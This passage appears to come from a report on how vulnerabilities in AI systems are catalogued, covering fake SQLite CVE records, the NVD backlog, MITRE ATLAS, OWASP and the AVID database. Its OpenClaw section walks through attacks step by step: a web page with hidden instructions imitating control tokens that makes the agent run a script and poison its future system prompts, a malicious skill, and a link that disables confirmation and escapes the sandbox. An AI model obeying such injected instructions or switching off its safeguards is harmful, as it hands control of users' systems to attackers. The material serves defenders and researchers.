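Berger writes that the NVD flagged the flaws as critical and that CISA agreed. But NIST's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026) still had no assessment from NIST, and SC Media's *Bogus SQLite vulnerabilities highlight flaws in CVE pipeline* attributes the added information to CISA, so the critical scores on the NVD's pages were probably CISA's. Someone who saw a 9.8 on a NIST website could easily have assumed NIST had examined the bug.

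Berger also argues that the NVD used to be a safety net, because its analysts validated new records until their work stalled in February 2024. This probably overstates what they did, since NIST's description of their work includes no step for reproducing a bug. A careful analyst might have noticed that SQLite's security page did not mention these flaws, but might also have just scored them from the advisories.

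Hipp warned users on 29 July that any new CVE Record about SQLite was probably fake. SUSE, which makes a Linux operating system, had told him that Claude judged many of the new records "fabricated". Another false SQLite entry reached the NVD on 30 July (OpenCVE, *CVE-2026-51294*, 2026). MITRE withdrew the records the next day. Hipp complained that MITRE accepted entries without validation but required validation before withdrawing one, and he credited the withdrawal to pressure from other organisations.

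Copies took longer to correct. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51297 (GCVE-0-2026-51297)* (2026) includes SUSE data that still rated that flaw "important" more than nine hours after MITRE withdrew it. Red Hat's data from 4 August lists 107 product entries as not affected and, oddly, four as "fixed". Red Hat explains in *CVE-2026-51300* that it analysed the flaw and found its products unaffected, and that SQLite calls the flaw fictitious. MITRE's notice gives only the reason that "it was not a security issue", which would also fit an honest mistake. Coopersmith had the impression that MITRE rejected the whole batch, so the one real bug may have lost its ID, if it had one.

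SQLite could gain control over such requests by becoming a CNA, as curl did. When a forum user suggested this, Hipp replied, "Yikes, that's a lot of process."

### The records NIST no longer analyses

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE record. Flaws in SQLite would probably still count as a priority because it is so widely used, but flaws in many AI tools are less likely to. NIST (2026) attributes the change to the volume of submissions, which grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and was nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Analysts processed almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind.

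The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) puts more of the blame on management. In February 2024 the contract for the analysts lapsed and work nearly stopped. NIST then promised to clear the backlog by the end of September, which required processing about 6,200 records a month. It has never managed more than 5,000. The database had no strategic plan, and the backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. Better management would have helped, but the Inspector General estimated that even a fully trained team working on nothing else could process only about 5,300 records a month.

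NIST gives priority to flaws that are already under attack, in federal software or in critical software. It calls all other records "lowest priority", although anyone can email to request an analysis of a particular one. It also set aside the backlog from before March 2026.

None of the three groups is specifically for AI. The definition of critical software includes programs with "direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources". An agent toolkit such as Strands, which can run code on its operator's computer, arguably fits, but if NIST reads the definition that broadly, it will also cover much ordinary software. A small library that prepares documents for a chatbot probably wouldn't qualify unless a federal agency used it. Otherwise, a flaw in that library would become a priority only after attackers had started exploiting the flaw.

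For the remaining AI tools, users depend mostly on what the CNA wrote. Amazon's records for Strands give exact version ranges, which a scanner can use without NIST's help. MITRE often enters "n/a" instead, as it did for Proofpoint, and a commenter on SQLite's forum says this is its general habit. If MITRE did the same for a flaw in a little-known AI library, a scanner that relies on the record could miss it. CISA fills some of these gaps, since it does nearly all the same kinds of analysis as NIST. However, it relied on the same false descriptions when it scored the SQLite entries.

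NIST has also stopped routinely adding a second severity score when the CNA has supplied one. Users lose a check on suppliers' scores, such as the one NIST provided for EchoLeak, though that check was weak. When the Inspector General's evaluators scored the same flaws independently, they agreed only 12% of the time. NIST responded that its analysts train for months and double-check every score.

### Complaints at the July forum

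The CVE Program held its forum on AI-enabled bug finding while the SQLite records were still public. More than 700 people from 70 countries had registered. According to the program's notes, work had risen sharply, and some participants said they had at least ten times as many reports as before. A minority had seen no meaningful change. These are impressions from people who chose to attend, and the organisers treated their survey as a trial run.

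Duplicate reports take time to handle even when the bug is real. Ken Williams of Broadcom, a chip and software company, described organisations finding a flaw themselves and then receiving reports of it from outsiders months later. False reports have become harder to spot because many are now long and well written. Stig Palmquist, who represented a network that archives code for the Perl programming language, said the length of such reports can hide a legitimate finding. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA, who had presented the AI working group's progress in 2024, warned of fabricated evidence and inflated severity scores. Galinkin thought models might score flaws better if they answered each CVSS question separately instead of producing a number directly.

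AI also saved some participants work, especially in drafting records and reproducing bugs. Researchers were generally more positive about automation than the volunteers who maintain open-source projects, many of whom still did nearly as much manual work as before. It helps explain the difference that a researcher can produce a report in minutes and leave the maintainer to check it.

Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security, a company that studies vulnerability data, argued against the alarm in a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled". He said that CVE exists to name flaws, and that its list is growing partly because more organisations now report them. He also said that only a small fraction of entries ever need urgent action. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence added that the number of published flaws is growing much faster than the number attackers use.

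Gamblin is right that a longer list doesn't by itself mean greater danger. The SQLite entries posed no danger, but Red Hat still had to analyse them. Gamblin's argument also depends on someone picking out the few urgent entries, which is harder when scores are unreliable or missing.

Chris Nims of the bank Capital One suggested spending less time on that choice, because engineers can take longer to decide whether a flaw is exploitable than to fix it. About 80% of the AI-written fixes Nims discussed needed no changes from a person. This approach works well for ordinary bugs, but not for flaws in a model's behaviour, which are rarely so easy to fix.

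The proposal most relevant to the SQLite case came from Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, whose team is developing a tool called MINT. It checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist, assesses the report against the project's security policy and writes a summary for a person to review. The first check should be enough to catch the SQLite report, which named a function missing from version 3.41. A fake report that named real functions would pass that check, so someone would still have to run the attack.

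### Proposals for rebuilding the NVD

On 12 August, NIST asked the public for ideas on modernizing the National Vulnerability Database, with a deadline of 13 October. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the request contains 30 questions. It mainly concerns how the database should handle AI-assisted bug finding and use AI itself. One question leaves room for discussing flaws in AI models. In it, NIST asks whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for an AI-driven environment, according to *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (ANSI, 2026).

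NIST was already building an AI tool, V-etalon, to help analyse records, according to its *Shaping the NVD for the Future*. The most detailed proposals about such tools are in *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), from disclose.io, a project that promotes vulnerability disclosure. The article recommends that NIST publish error rates, label which information a person has reviewed, set a deadline for handling corrections, and have a person review anything used in decisions about legal or contractual compliance. It also points out that outsiders can influence the text of CVE Records, so an AI that reads them is exposed to prompt injection.

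Other suggestions went beyond the tool. Karthik Swarnam of the security company ArmorCode wanted the database to help users decide which flaws to deal with first (Mitchell, 2026, *NIST seeks input to modernise vulnerability database*). *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, called for structural changes to the whole CVE system.

A deadline for corrections would have helped SQLite most. Labels for AI-written analysis would have done little, because the records were already false before analysis. The disclose.io article acknowledges that the CVE Program and its CNAs are mostly responsible for the quality of the original data. It advises commenters to state which fixes NIST could make and which would need changes to the CNA rules.

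### Reproducing a claim about a model

JFrog could disprove the SQLite entries because anyone can download version 3.41.0, read its code and run it. If the repository had instead contained 55 jailbreaks for a hosted chatbot, each with a prompt and a dangerous answer, testers would have had no line numbers to look up. They could have tried the prompts, but a refusal would not have shown that the reporter invented the answer.

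A registry for such flaws therefore has to collect enough detail for a second tester to repeat the test and compare success rates. This includes the full prompt, the model version and settings, the date, the number of attempts and successes, and the rule for what counts as a success.

People can invent numbers as easily as screenshots, so someone independent still has to run the test. If the model is hosted, the developer may be the only one with access to the reported version, and the developer has an interest in the result. A registry could ask developers to keep that version available to an outside tester for a few months, though this would cost them money and might keep a dangerous model running.

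Waiting for confirmation before assigning any ID would also be a mistake, because people need a name for a claim while they check it. The CVE rule for undecided CNAs reflects this need. The SQLite records caused trouble because programs treated them as established flaws. A machine-readable "unconfirmed" label would have let Red Hat open a ticket without rating the flaw 10.0.

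## MITRE ATLAS: a catalogue of attack techniques

MITRE also maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a public catalogue for AI that lists methods of attack rather than flaws in particular products. Its entry for prompt injection covers EchoLeak, the Codex leak and similar attacks on future products. Evidence for an entry only has to show that the method has worked somewhere, whereas evidence for a CVE Record for SQLite should show that a certain version of the program contains a bug.

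### Numbers borrowed from network security

ATLAS copies its structure from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how intruders break into ordinary computer networks and what they do once inside. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, MITRE worked with Microsoft and others on the first version, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, in 2020 and relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021. The website opened that June with 30 techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021).

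The catalogue has five kinds of entry. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing passwords. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and a sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique. Mitigations are defences against particular techniques. Case studies describe whole attacks and match each step to a technique.

An ID's format shows what kind of entry it refers to. AML.TA0006 is the tactic Persistence (keeping a foothold), AML.T0051 is the technique LLM Prompt Injection, and AML.T0051.001 is its sub-technique for indirect injection. AML.M0024 is a mitigation. AML.CS0051 is a case study that also involves prompt injection, but its number matches the technique's by coincidence.

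Fourteen of the 16 tactics in the data for version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers any way of reaching a model, from typing prompts into a website to full knowledge of its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to practise on, as the Proofpoint researchers did.

An ID stays the same when MITRE renames the entry. CIRCL's older copy of the catalogue calls AML.T0000 "Search for Victim's Publicly Available Research Materials", while MITRE now calls it "Search Open Technical Databases". A years-old citation of the ID therefore still leads readers to the right page. The list also skips AML.T0058, and MITRE has not renumbered the later entries to fill the gap.

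### One technique entry

The Proofpoint attack began with scores that outsiders could read in bounced emails. ATLAS has an entry for this kind of leak:

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| ID | AML.T0063 |
| Name | Discover AI Model Outputs |
| Description | An attacker finds outputs, such as class scores, that the system does not need to show and that are not meant for users. They may be in logs or in an API's responses. They can help the attacker find weaknesses in the model and develop attacks. |
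| Platforms | Predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI |
| Maturity | Demonstrated |
| Created | 12 March 2025 |
| Last modified | 27 May 2026 |
| References | None |
| ATT&CK counterpart | None |

The ATLAS entry has no field for a vendor, product or version, so any company with a spam filter, fraud detector or chatbot can use it to check what its own system reveals. MITRE's CVE Record for Proofpoint listed those same fields as "n/a", which was a defect in that record.

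MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* entry shows how a technique is divided into sub-techniques. Besides indirect injection, it includes direct injection, in which the attacker types the prompt, and triggered injection, which takes effect after a user action or an event in the system.

PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the ATLAS data, places the technique under the tactic Execution and lists AI Telemetry Logging among the mitigations. Logs can help someone find out later what happened, but they don't stop a model from following instructions in a malicious email. ATLAS mitigations are general measures like this rather than patches.

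### What the maturity label measures

Each technique has a maturity level, which MITRE introduced in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise (a simulated attack) or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

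The website can filter techniques by these levels, so a bank with a small security team can start with the techniques attackers already use. The label also partly addresses the problem with the SQLite records, which didn't distinguish claims from tested results.

However, the label depends on what someone has documented, which makes some ratings odd. Reading pre-prints to learn about a target's AI is "Demonstrated", but reading journals and conference papers is only "Feasible", even though attackers can obviously read those too. ATLAS also has separate entries for extracting a model's system prompt (the hidden instructions from its developer) and for discovering it. The entries differ mainly in the attacker's purpose, which is to steal valuable text in the first and to prepare for a further attack in the second. MITRE rates extraction "Feasible" and discovery "Demonstrated", although demonstrating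 either would normally show that the other is possible too.

The label also doesn't include an attack success rate, so a prompt that rarely works can have the same rating as one that nearly always works.

The ratings give some idea of how much evidence about AI attacks comes from researchers. In the July 2026 data, 23 entries, counting sub-techniques, are numbered from AML.T0055 to AML.T0074. Four are ordinary hacking methods, such as impersonating a colleague, and MITRE rates all four "Realized". Of the 19 specific to AI, 17 are rated "Demonstrated" and only one, crafting prompts to get past a system's defences, is rated "Realized". These entries are only part of the catalogue, and some important AI techniques outside this range, including jailbreaks, are also "Realized".

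### OpenClaw, step by step

OpenClaw, formerly called ClawdBot, is an AI assistant that people run on their own devices and talk to through chat apps. It can use files, passwords and other programs without constant supervision, and users can extend it with add-ons called skills. In early 2026 researchers published several attacks on it within days of each other. On 9 February, six days after the last of them, MITRE (2026) released an investigation that includes four of the attacks as ATLAS case studies.

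AML.CS0051 describes the most elaborate attack on the model itself. Researchers at HiddenLayer built a web page containing hidden instructions. The page imitated OpenClaw's control tokens, which are markers that tell the model how to treat a piece of text. This tricked the model into silently calling a tool that ran the researchers' script. The script added malicious instructions to future system prompts, so the attack continued after the visit to the page. From then on, the researchers could send new commands from a remote server.

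According to PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, the full case study has 18 steps and 17 techniques. The table condenses the steps into six stages and gives the closest ATLAS entry for each.

| Stage | Tactic | Closest technique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find out which markers the system uses | Discovery | Special Character Sets (AML.T0069.000) |
| Write the malicious instructions | Resource Development | LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065) |
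| OpenClaw reads the page and follows them | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) |
| The model calls a tool that runs the script | Execution | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| The script changes future system prompts | Persistence | AI Agent Context Poisoning |
| The attacker sends further commands | Command and Control | None in MITRE's summary of the investigation |

Breaking the attack into stages helps because a defender doesn't have to block it at every stage. Even if no one can reliably keep the model from obeying the page, the operator could still stop it from running code after it has read outside text, or keep scripts from editing the model's instructions. MITRE's suggestions for indirect injection include the first measure, called "Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data".

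The other three case studies needed less from the model, or nothing at all:

- In AML.CS0048, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The researcher could read passwords for connected services in the configuration file and, by sending chat messages, gain full control of the container (the isolated environment) in which the agent ran.
- In AML.CS0049, researchers put a malicious prompt inside a skill and shared it on ClawdHub, a public registry. They also exploited flaws in an API to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads in an hour.
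- In AML.CS0050, clicking a link was enough. The web page sent commands to OpenClaw through the user's browser, turned off the request for confirmation, escaped from the agent's restricted environment and ran code on the computer itself, all within milliseconds.

Only the last of these has a CVE ID in MITRE's account, CVE-2026-25253. It suits CVE well because the attack went through OpenClaw's server settings, and a programmer could correct how the software handled such requests. The open control panels result partly from how people set up their own copies, and PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* links no CVE Record to that case.

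### How far the OpenClaw findings go

MITRE calls the four attacks "critical incidents", but researchers carried out or discovered all of them, and PromptRiskDB labels at least two of the case studies "Exercise". The attacks are good evidence that the methods work, but much weaker evidence of what criminals will do. MITRE relies on them too heavily when it suggests using the most frequent techniques to prioritise the likeliest vulnerabilities. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) also refers to "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". Four attacks, which researchers presumably chose because they were interesting, can't establish which vulnerabilities are likeliest or which techniques adversaries rely on.

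It is also doubtful that the techniques are new. MITRE reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but adds that all the techniques had already been demonstrated or used elsewhere. At least five in its table, including AI Agent Context Poisoning and Modify AI Agent Configuration, were already in the September 2025 release.

The same table has a column for "unique OpenClaw vulnerabilities", most of which are design choices. OpenClaw stored text from web pages and commands from its user in the same memory, with no record of which to trust. It did not ask for approval before deleting files. Other agents could easily have the same problems, so "weakness" would be a better word than "vulnerability". The mitigations for three of the techniques, including changing the agent's configuration, were "Still Under Investigation".

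MITRE also named the techniques without giving their IDs, and at least one name differs slightly from the catalogue's. "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool" is presumably the entry that the September 2025 release calls "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", but a program matching exact names would not connect the two.

### From 30 techniques to 101

The table's counts for 2021 and September 2025 come from MITRE. The November 2025 counts come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and the May 2026 counts come from AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived copy of the data.

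| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | – | – | – |

Many of the recent additions to ATLAS concern agents. In September 2025 MITRE added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques, most of them about agents, after working with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. The new techniques include planting false information in an agent's memory and taking passwords from its configuration. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation", because language models had gone from using a few plugins to using many kinds of programs.

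Some of the additions are old methods, such as searching a computer for carelessly stored passwords, that MITRE included because attackers also use them against AI systems. Others split an existing method into narrower ones. The longer list therefore doesn't show that AI systems have become three times as dangerous.

MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). Frequent releases suit a field where an agent like OpenClaw can become popular in weeks, but they make it more important to record which version someone used. The dates in the data aren't fully reliable for identifying versions. Version 2026.07 lists the whole collection as last changed on 27 May, but its entry for Masquerading (disguising malicious files) changed on 31 July. Software that checked only the collection's date would miss the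 newer text.

### Contributors, and evidence of use

Anyone can propose a technique, mitigation or case study through the website. Much of the work has come through the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group within MITRE that companies pay to join or otherwise support. Its AI project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies in the phase that ended in April 2026. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for contributing, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Siemens and five banks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on that list, so much of the project's outside expertise came from companies that buy or defend AI systems.

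Cunningham and Dotter describe new forms for submissions but no test that a submission must pass. In practice, the lowest maturity level implies a minimum, since somebody must have made the technique work in research. Beyond that, MITRE has to judge whether a proposal is a new technique, a variation on an old one or an example for a case study. Contributors such as Zenity also sell protection against the attacks they propose, which makes independent evidence for each entry more valuable. That isn't a reason to reject their proposals, because people who study agents for a living are likely to notice new attacks first.

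The Center's *2025 Impact Report* counts more than 50 member organisations and data contributors, but membership doesn't show that anyone at those organisations uses ATLAS day to day. Other people's documents and tools are better evidence of use. For example, OpenClaw's developers based their draft *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* on the catalogue. It covers threats to the OpenClaw agent, its connections to chat apps and its skill marketplace, and invites readers to report more.

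Security tools can also carry the IDs. Tenzir, which makes security data software, documents a shared format for logging security events that has fields for ATLAS tactics, techniques and mitigations. MISP, a platform organisations use to exchange information about attacks, includes a copy of the catalogue. Both make it easy for one company to tell another which technique it has seen, but neither shows how often people actually record the IDs.

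Other signs of use are modest. By the end of March 2026, 121 people had starred the ATLAS data on GitHub and 26 had made their own copies, according to Ecosyste.ms, though most readers probably use the website. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, includes ATLAS techniques, but MITRE's page on indirect prompt injection, *Indirect*, has no defensive information connected to it "(yet)".

ATT&CK may draw attention away from ATLAS. It is far bigger, with 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks in the October 2026 release, and security teams have built their work around it for years. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces that this release also adds techniques focused on AI. 三村 (2026) reports in a Japanese news article, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, that they include prompt injection and data theft through AI agents. MITRE therefore now lists prompt injection in both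 catalogues. ATLAS entries have a field for a matching ATT&CK ID, which could keep the two catalogues connected if MITRE fills it in.

### The same attack in NIST's and OWASP's lists

Two other widely cited lists also classify attacks or risks, and each answers a different question about the HiddenLayer attack on OpenClaw.

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), is closer to a textbook than to a log of attacks. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage in its life, and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. It lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks for predictive systems, such as spam filters, and adds misuse for generative AI. These distinctions help researchers compare results, because an attack that needs the model's weights is a different threat from one that needs only a web page.

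On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft of the next edition, with comments due by 18 December. The draft concentrates on agents and indexes attacks on them separately so that people can refer to a specific entry. It also replaces "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", throughout its description of the systems it covers. NIST says the document should establish a common language, but changing the field's most basic term could work against that aim, since someone who searches for "agentic AI" could miss a document about "Agentic SI".

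In its Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, OWASP ranks the risks it considers most important for people who build products on language models. The 2025 edition includes prompt injection, supply-chain problems, poor handling of a model's output and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power or independence than its task requires. Much of the list's appeal is probably that a programmer can read it in an afternoon.

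| List | What it classifies | Where the OpenClaw attack belongs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ATLAS | Steps that attackers take | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), followed by tool invocation, context poisoning and others |
| NIST | Attacks, by the type of system and the attacker's aims, knowledge and abilities | Indirect prompt injection against a deployed generative system, by someone who controls a web page but not the model |
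| OWASP, 2025 | Risks in an application | LLM01, Prompt Injection, and LLM06, Excessive Agency |

The three complement each other fairly well. ATLAS gives the sequence of events, NIST shows how little access the attacker needed, and OWASP helps the developer identify the decision that made the attack so damaging, which was to let an agent that reads strangers' web pages run code.

OWASP's numbers are the least suitable as lasting identifiers because they are positions in a ranking. LLM06 was Sensitive Information Disclosure in the 2023 edition and became Excessive Agency in 2025, so an old report that cites "LLM06" without a year could be referring to either category. ATLAS numbers don't rank techniques by importance, so MITRE has no need to reassign them.

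### One technique, three patches

An administrator can't use any of these lists to determine whether a particular product is safe to run. For example, three flaws in Amazon's Strands Agents each let a model switch off a safeguard. All three fit the ATLAS technique Modify AI Agent Configuration, which MITRE's OpenClaw report associates with attacks that disable an agent's security features. But each flaw needed its own patch, and an administrator would have to consult the CVE Records, rather than the ATLAS technique, to find out which of the three patches an installed version lacks.

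A case study comes closer because it names a product, though it still describes a past attack. AML.CS0051 reports that HiddenLayer took control of OpenClaw in February 2026, but PromptRiskDB's copy doesn't link to a CVE Record that could lead readers to an affected version or a patch. The one-click attack does have such a record, CVE-2026-25253.

The technique remains useful after the patch, however. Once Amazon had fixed the first Strands flaw in August, its CVE ID was of little further use to anyone who had updated. Testers could still use the technique to check whether a model could switch off the safeguards in each of the package's other tools. A tester who had done so might have found the remaining two flaws before Amazon announced them in August and October.

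## The AI Vulnerability Database

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which assigned identifiers to the Cylance and Proofpoint cases, set out to record both attacks and unintended failures, such as a model that stereotypes women when nobody is attacking it. ATLAS has no entry for that kind of failure because it catalogues deliberate attacks. AVID lists 740 reports and 39 vulnerabilities, but nearly three quarters of the reports came from automated tests, and it has stopped adding vulnerabilities until the field agrees on what counts as one.

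### A volunteer project with a wide definition

According to AVID's *2023 in review*, a small group built the first version of the database over the 2022 holiday season and put it online in January 2023. They described it as a "purely grassroots effort with no deep pockets backing us". In April, its parent organisation, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), became a recognised US non-profit. The Brown Institute for Media Innovation awarded a grant in May. The institute's *AVID* lists the project's aims, including a community-led editorial process, a community-led taxonomy and a governance structure that lets outsiders participate.

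Volunteers do much of the work. According to AVID's *Community*, anyone can submit a failure report through a form for the AVID team to review, or propose an entry directly in the project's public code repository. AVID was also a partner in a White House-supported public test of AI models at the DEF CON 31 security conference, according to Data & Society's *Borhane Blili-Hamelin*. NIST (2024) lists ARVA among the first members of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium.

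AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines AI vulnerabilities to include both security holes and "modes of unintentional failures", such as demographic bias or poor training data. This definition is much wider than CVE's, and an AVID vulnerability is closer to a flaw in the broad sense. The project wanted to extend and connect three existing collections: the NVD's security holes, ATLAS's case studies and the AI Incident Database's accounts of harm (AVID's *Introduction*).

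### The taxonomy and the two kinds of entry

The Effect view, one of two in AVID's original taxonomy, is meant for auditors and sorts failures into three domains called Security, Ethics and Performance (SEP). This table condenses the full matrix, which *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces.

| Domain | Categories | Examples of subcategories |
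| --- | --- | --- |
| Security | Software vulnerability, supply chain compromise, over-permissive API, model bypass, exfiltration, data poisoning | Adversarial example, model theft |
| Ethics | Bias and discrimination, explainability, user actions, misinformation | Group fairness, toxicity |
| Performance | Data issues, model issues, privacy, safety | Accuracy, physical safety |

The taxonomy puts privacy under Performance and information leaks through an API under Security, so a chatbot reciting a customer's password could reasonably be classified under either.

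The Lifecycle view, meant for developers, has six stages: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, model development, evaluation and deployment (AVID's *Taxonomy Library*). It is often unclear whether the stage assigned to a failure is where it arose or where somebody noticed it. AVID files gender bias in an early language model under "Evaluation", although the bias presumably came from the training data, so the label does little to help a developer decide which step to change.

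The database has two layers. Majumdar's *Introducing AVID v0.1* describes a vulnerability as high-level evidence of a failure mode and a report as one example of it. This design suits AI models well because one vulnerability entry could give a jailbreak a lasting name, and each report under it could give the attack success rate for one version of the model. AVID could record a partial fix by adding a report with the new rate.

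AVID's *Database* ranks the four types of report by how much quantitative evidence they contain. An Issue is based on one or a few samples, and an Advisory is based on several incidents. A Measurement includes data and a metric, and a Detection is a Measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical.

### Two entries, field by field

The first vulnerability entry from 2022 concerns BERT, a 2018 Google language model that fills in missing words. The report from 2026 concerns Kimi K2, a chatbot model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

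| Field | AVID-2022-V001 | AVID-2026-R0133 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description | Gender bias in sentence completion | Evaluation with the garak scanner, using the test dan.DanInTheWild |
| Evidence | Two reports, R0001 and R0003 | 100 passes in 256 attempts |
| Developer | Blank | Moonshot AI |
| Deployer | Hugging Face | Together AI |
| Model | bert-base-uncased | Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 |
| Domain and subcategory | Ethics, Group Fairness (E0101) | Security, Adversarial Example (S0403) |
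| Lifecycle stage | Evaluation (L05) | Evaluation (L05) |
| Class or type | LLM evaluation | Measurement |
| Credits | Harry Saini of AVID and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face | Blank |
| Date | 23 December 2022 | 20 February 2026 |

The BERT entry, AVID (2022), says that the model shows "significant gender bias" but gives no number. One of its supporting reports, AVID (2022), describes a test in which the tester gave BERT sentences that mentioned a profession and had a pronoun missing, then looked at which pronouns it filled in. AVID calls this report a Detection, its most quantitative type, yet the page shows no score, threshold or test result, so readers have to follow the links to find out how biased BERT was.

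AVID gave another model, xlm-roberta-base, its own entry for the same kind of bias. CVE's counting rules also give separate entries to products that don't share code. Leaving the developer blank is harder to defend, since Google is best placed to respond and Hugging Face only hosts the model.

The Kimi K2 report contains a rate measured with garak, an open-source scanner that sends a model batches of test prompts, called probes, and uses programs called detectors to judge the answers. The probe is named after "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a family of jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to play an AI without rules. AVID (2026) records 100 passes in 256 attempts, so the model failed 156 times, or 60.9%. The page shows 39.1 as the score, just below a sentence about counting failures, so readers could easily mistake it for the failure rate.

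If the attempts were independent, the true rate is probably between about 55% and 67%. But the report does not show whether garak tried 256 different prompts once each or repeated a smaller number. This matters because a rate across prompts, like Cylance's rate across files, doesn't measure how reliable a particular prompt is. The report also omits the prompts, the model's settings and the detector's rule for what counts as a failure. Anyone can look up the probe and detector in garak's public code if they know which version the tester used.

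The written explanation is misleading. It describes the probe as part of a group that evaluates "the performance of the DAN model", but DAN is a type of prompt, not a model. The explanation reads as though a program wrote it from the probe's name.

The classification is too coarse as well. AVID (2026) describes a prompt injection test in which Kimi K2 failed 158 of 256 attempts, or 61.7%. AVID files it under Adversarial Example, the same subcategory as the DAN test. Users searching by subcategory therefore cannot separate jailbreaks from prompt injections, whereas ATLAS gives the two different technique numbers.

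### Reports in which nothing failed

AVID defines a report as an occurrence of a failure mode, but some of the scanner reports record no failure. Kimi K2 passed all 256 attempts at a test that hides text in an unusual encoding (AVID, 2026). It also passed another test, which had only three attempts (AVID, 2026). The model scored 0% on a test with a single attempt (AVID, 2026).

These results differ greatly in strength as evidence. A model that fails half the time has a 12.5% chance of passing three independent attempts, so three passes are weak evidence of reliability. A model that fails one time in a hundred has less than an 8% chance of passing 256. The single failure shows only that the model can fail. AVID lists it as a Measurement, although one sample would normally make it an Issue. The type seems to depend on which tool produced the result, not on the amount of evidence.

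Passing test results are worth keeping because they show what has already been tested and give later testers a baseline. However, they belong in a database of test results rather than a vulnerability database, and their inclusion means that some of the 740 reports do not describe failures.

### The 2026 rebuild

Krawczyk and colleagues, writing in March 2026, counted only ten reports and 40 vulnerabilities in AVID and described its activity as "not continuous". The rebuild that year added 277 reports and narrowed the database's scope, as Majumdar announced in *What's New in AVID*. AVID now covers general-purpose AI: downloadable generative models, models accessed over the internet, developers' tools and libraries, and finished applications and agents. Entries about spam filters, face recognition and robots remain as "legacy entries".

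The narrower scope is sensible for a small project, since nobody could keep up with every machine-learning system, but it gives up part of the original aim. An unfair loan-scoring model is the sort of unintended failure that CVE ignores, and it would probably no longer qualify.

The new reports came from several places:

- CVE Records about AI software, which AVID took from a security digest by Mileva and a list of flaws in OpenClaw
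- Results from garak and from Inspect, an open-source program for running AI evaluations
- Jailbreaks from 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for reporting them
- Failures that Wiz, The Browser Company and Mindgard had reported

AVID also stopped requiring the SEP taxonomy. Its new Taxonomy Library lets an organisation classify the same entry by SEP category, CVSS score, ATLAS technique or a scheme of its own. Mann and Christey wanted the same freedom for users of CVE. Someone still has to classify each entry, though, and the Kimi K2 reports have only SEP categories.

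The project's software can now import ATLAS case studies, NVD entries and scanner results. It can also take a web address, read the page with an AI agent and fill in a report. Majumdar calls the long submission form a "pain point" for almost all of AVID's early submitters, so the agent should bring in reports that people wouldn't otherwise have bothered to write. But the agent can only be as accurate as the page. Given one of the false SQLite advisories, it could have written a tidy report about a nonexistent bug. A malicious page could also contain a prompt injection aimed at the agent. Someone at AVID therefore needs to check the claim as well as the form, and the mistaken description of DAN suggests that reviewers don't read every bulk import closely.

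### No new vulnerabilities without a definition

Since the rebuild, AVID has kept every new submission as a report. Majumdar explains that the community has not yet agreed on a definition of an AI vulnerability, and that AVID wants to work with other organisations on a standard one. He gives no date or procedure for doing so.

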